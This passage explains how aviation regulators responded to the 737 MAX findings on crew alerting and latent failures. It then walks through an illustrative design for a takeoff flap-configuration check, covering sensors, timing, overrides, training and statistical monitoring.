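Boeing assumed that 737 MAX pilots would counter an unwanted MCAS command with the trim controls and use an existing emergency procedure if necessary. In 2019 the NTSB found that Boeing's simulator tests had reproduced the stabiliser's movement but not the false angle-of-attack reading that could cause it. The test pilots therefore did not face the stall warning and the airspeed and altitude alerts that such a reading also sets off. The NTSB recommended that safety analyses account for the effect of all these alerts on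 the crew.

In December 2020, Congress passed a law requiring the FAA to review its assumptions about how pilots respond. From December 2022, the law also barred the FAA from certifying a new airliner unless its alerting system distinguished warnings, cautions and advisories and helped the crew decide what to deal with first. Congress later exempted the MAX 7 and MAX 10 but required improvements across the MAX family, including another source of angle-of-attack information and a way to shut off stall and overspeed alerts.

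When EASA cleared the MAX to fly again in January 2021, it allowed crews to pull a circuit breaker to stop a false stall warning from shaking the control column. Investigators at Detroit had considered whether someone silenced a warning in much the same way. An approved procedure is safer than an improvised one because the crew knows which protection it has removed. But someone must remember to close the breaker afterwards, and a forgotten one disabled the takeoff warning at Lanzarote.

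In 2024 the FAA adopted requirements on latent failures similar to those EASA had introduced in 2020. Manufacturers must eliminate significant latent failures where practical, or else reduce the time they can stay hidden. If two failures are enough to cause a catastrophe and one could stay hidden for more than one flight, the probability of the hidden failure must not exceed one in 1,000. This limit applies to combinations of equipment failures, so it does not directly cover a failed takeoff warning combined with a crew that forgets to set the flaps.

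### Designing a takeoff flap check

The following example applies the recommendations to a new flap check for an airliner. Its rates are illustrative, as in the earlier takeoff examples.

1. **Measure the flaps and slats.** Sensors on both wings measure the position of the surfaces themselves, not the lever. This catches a forgotten lever, and also flaps that did not move when the crew used it.

2. **Choose the reference.** The check compares the measured position with the setting planned for this takeoff. If the crew enters the wrong setting and then selects it, the two will match, so the computer also calculates a setting from the aircraft's weight, the runway and the temperature. That calculation is not fully independent, because a wrong weight could mislead both the crew and the computer.

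3. **Decide when to check.** The first comparison takes place when the crew opens the before-takeoff checklist, while there is still time to fix a mistake calmly. A second takes place when the engines approach takeoff power. US rules require the trigger for a takeoff warning to work at every approved power setting and temperature, so the designer should not rely on throttle position alone, which failed in the cold at Anchorage.

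4. **Separate the two comparisons.** The checklist and the takeoff warning use different sensors, power supplies and software where practical. They also use different evidence that the aircraft is on the ground, so that one stuck relay cannot disable both.

5. **Make a dead check visible.** The display shows "FLAP CHECK ACTIVE" only while it receives fresh results from the warning computer. A separately powered monitor displays an amber message if the results stop. Suppose the warning fails once in 10,000 hours and the crew test it every 10 hours. If the monitor immediately reveals 95% of failures, and the crew do not take off until mechanics have fixed them, the average time the warning is unknowingly dead falls from 0.05% to 0.0025%. The crew test remains necessary for the other 5%.

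6. **Show the evidence.** An alert gives the planned setting and the position measured on each wing, such as "PLANNED 5, LEFT 0, RIGHT 0". The crew can then distinguish a forgotten lever from a disagreement between the wings. A single message reading "CONFIG" would leave them to work this out during the takeoff run.

7. **Keep false warnings rare.** The takeoff warning waits briefly to see whether a mismatch lasts, and the airline records every activation. Adding the early comparison has an awkward side effect. If it catches 90% of real mistakes but the takeoff warning still gives 1,000 false alarms per million takeoffs, the share of its alarms that are true falls from about 9% to 1%. The early comparison therefore also has to expose faulty sensors, so that mechanics can fix them before they cause a false warning on the runway.

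8. **Limit the override.** The crew can suppress a faulty warning for one takeoff only, using a guarded switch that no normal procedure requires. An amber message stays on while the warning is off, and the system automatically sends a report to the mechanics. Before the next takeoff, the warning switches itself back on.

9. **Keep the pilots looking.** One pilot reads the flap position aloud from the gauge before the screen displays the planned setting or the computer's verdict. The other compares it with the planned setting on a printed card. Only then does the checklist line turn green. The crew use this slower method for the flaps and a few other critical items.

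10. **Train for both kinds of failure.** In the simulator, crews sometimes find the flaps wrong and the warning silent, and sometimes the flaps right and the warning sounding. The Berlin experiments suggest that practising only one of these would not prepare them for the other. The airline tests crews again months later to find out whether the effect has lasted.

11. **Count the successes and the misses.** Flight recorders show how often crews had the wrong flap setting when they opened the checklist and what happened next. If that occurs once in 10,000 takeoffs, a large airline will collect about 100 cases in a million takeoffs. If the check catches all 100, the airline can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 3% of such mistakes. A smaller airline with 50,000 takeoffs would have only about five cases, and catching all five would still be consistent with a miss rate of up to 45%. Small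 airlines would therefore need to combine their records to find out whether the check works.
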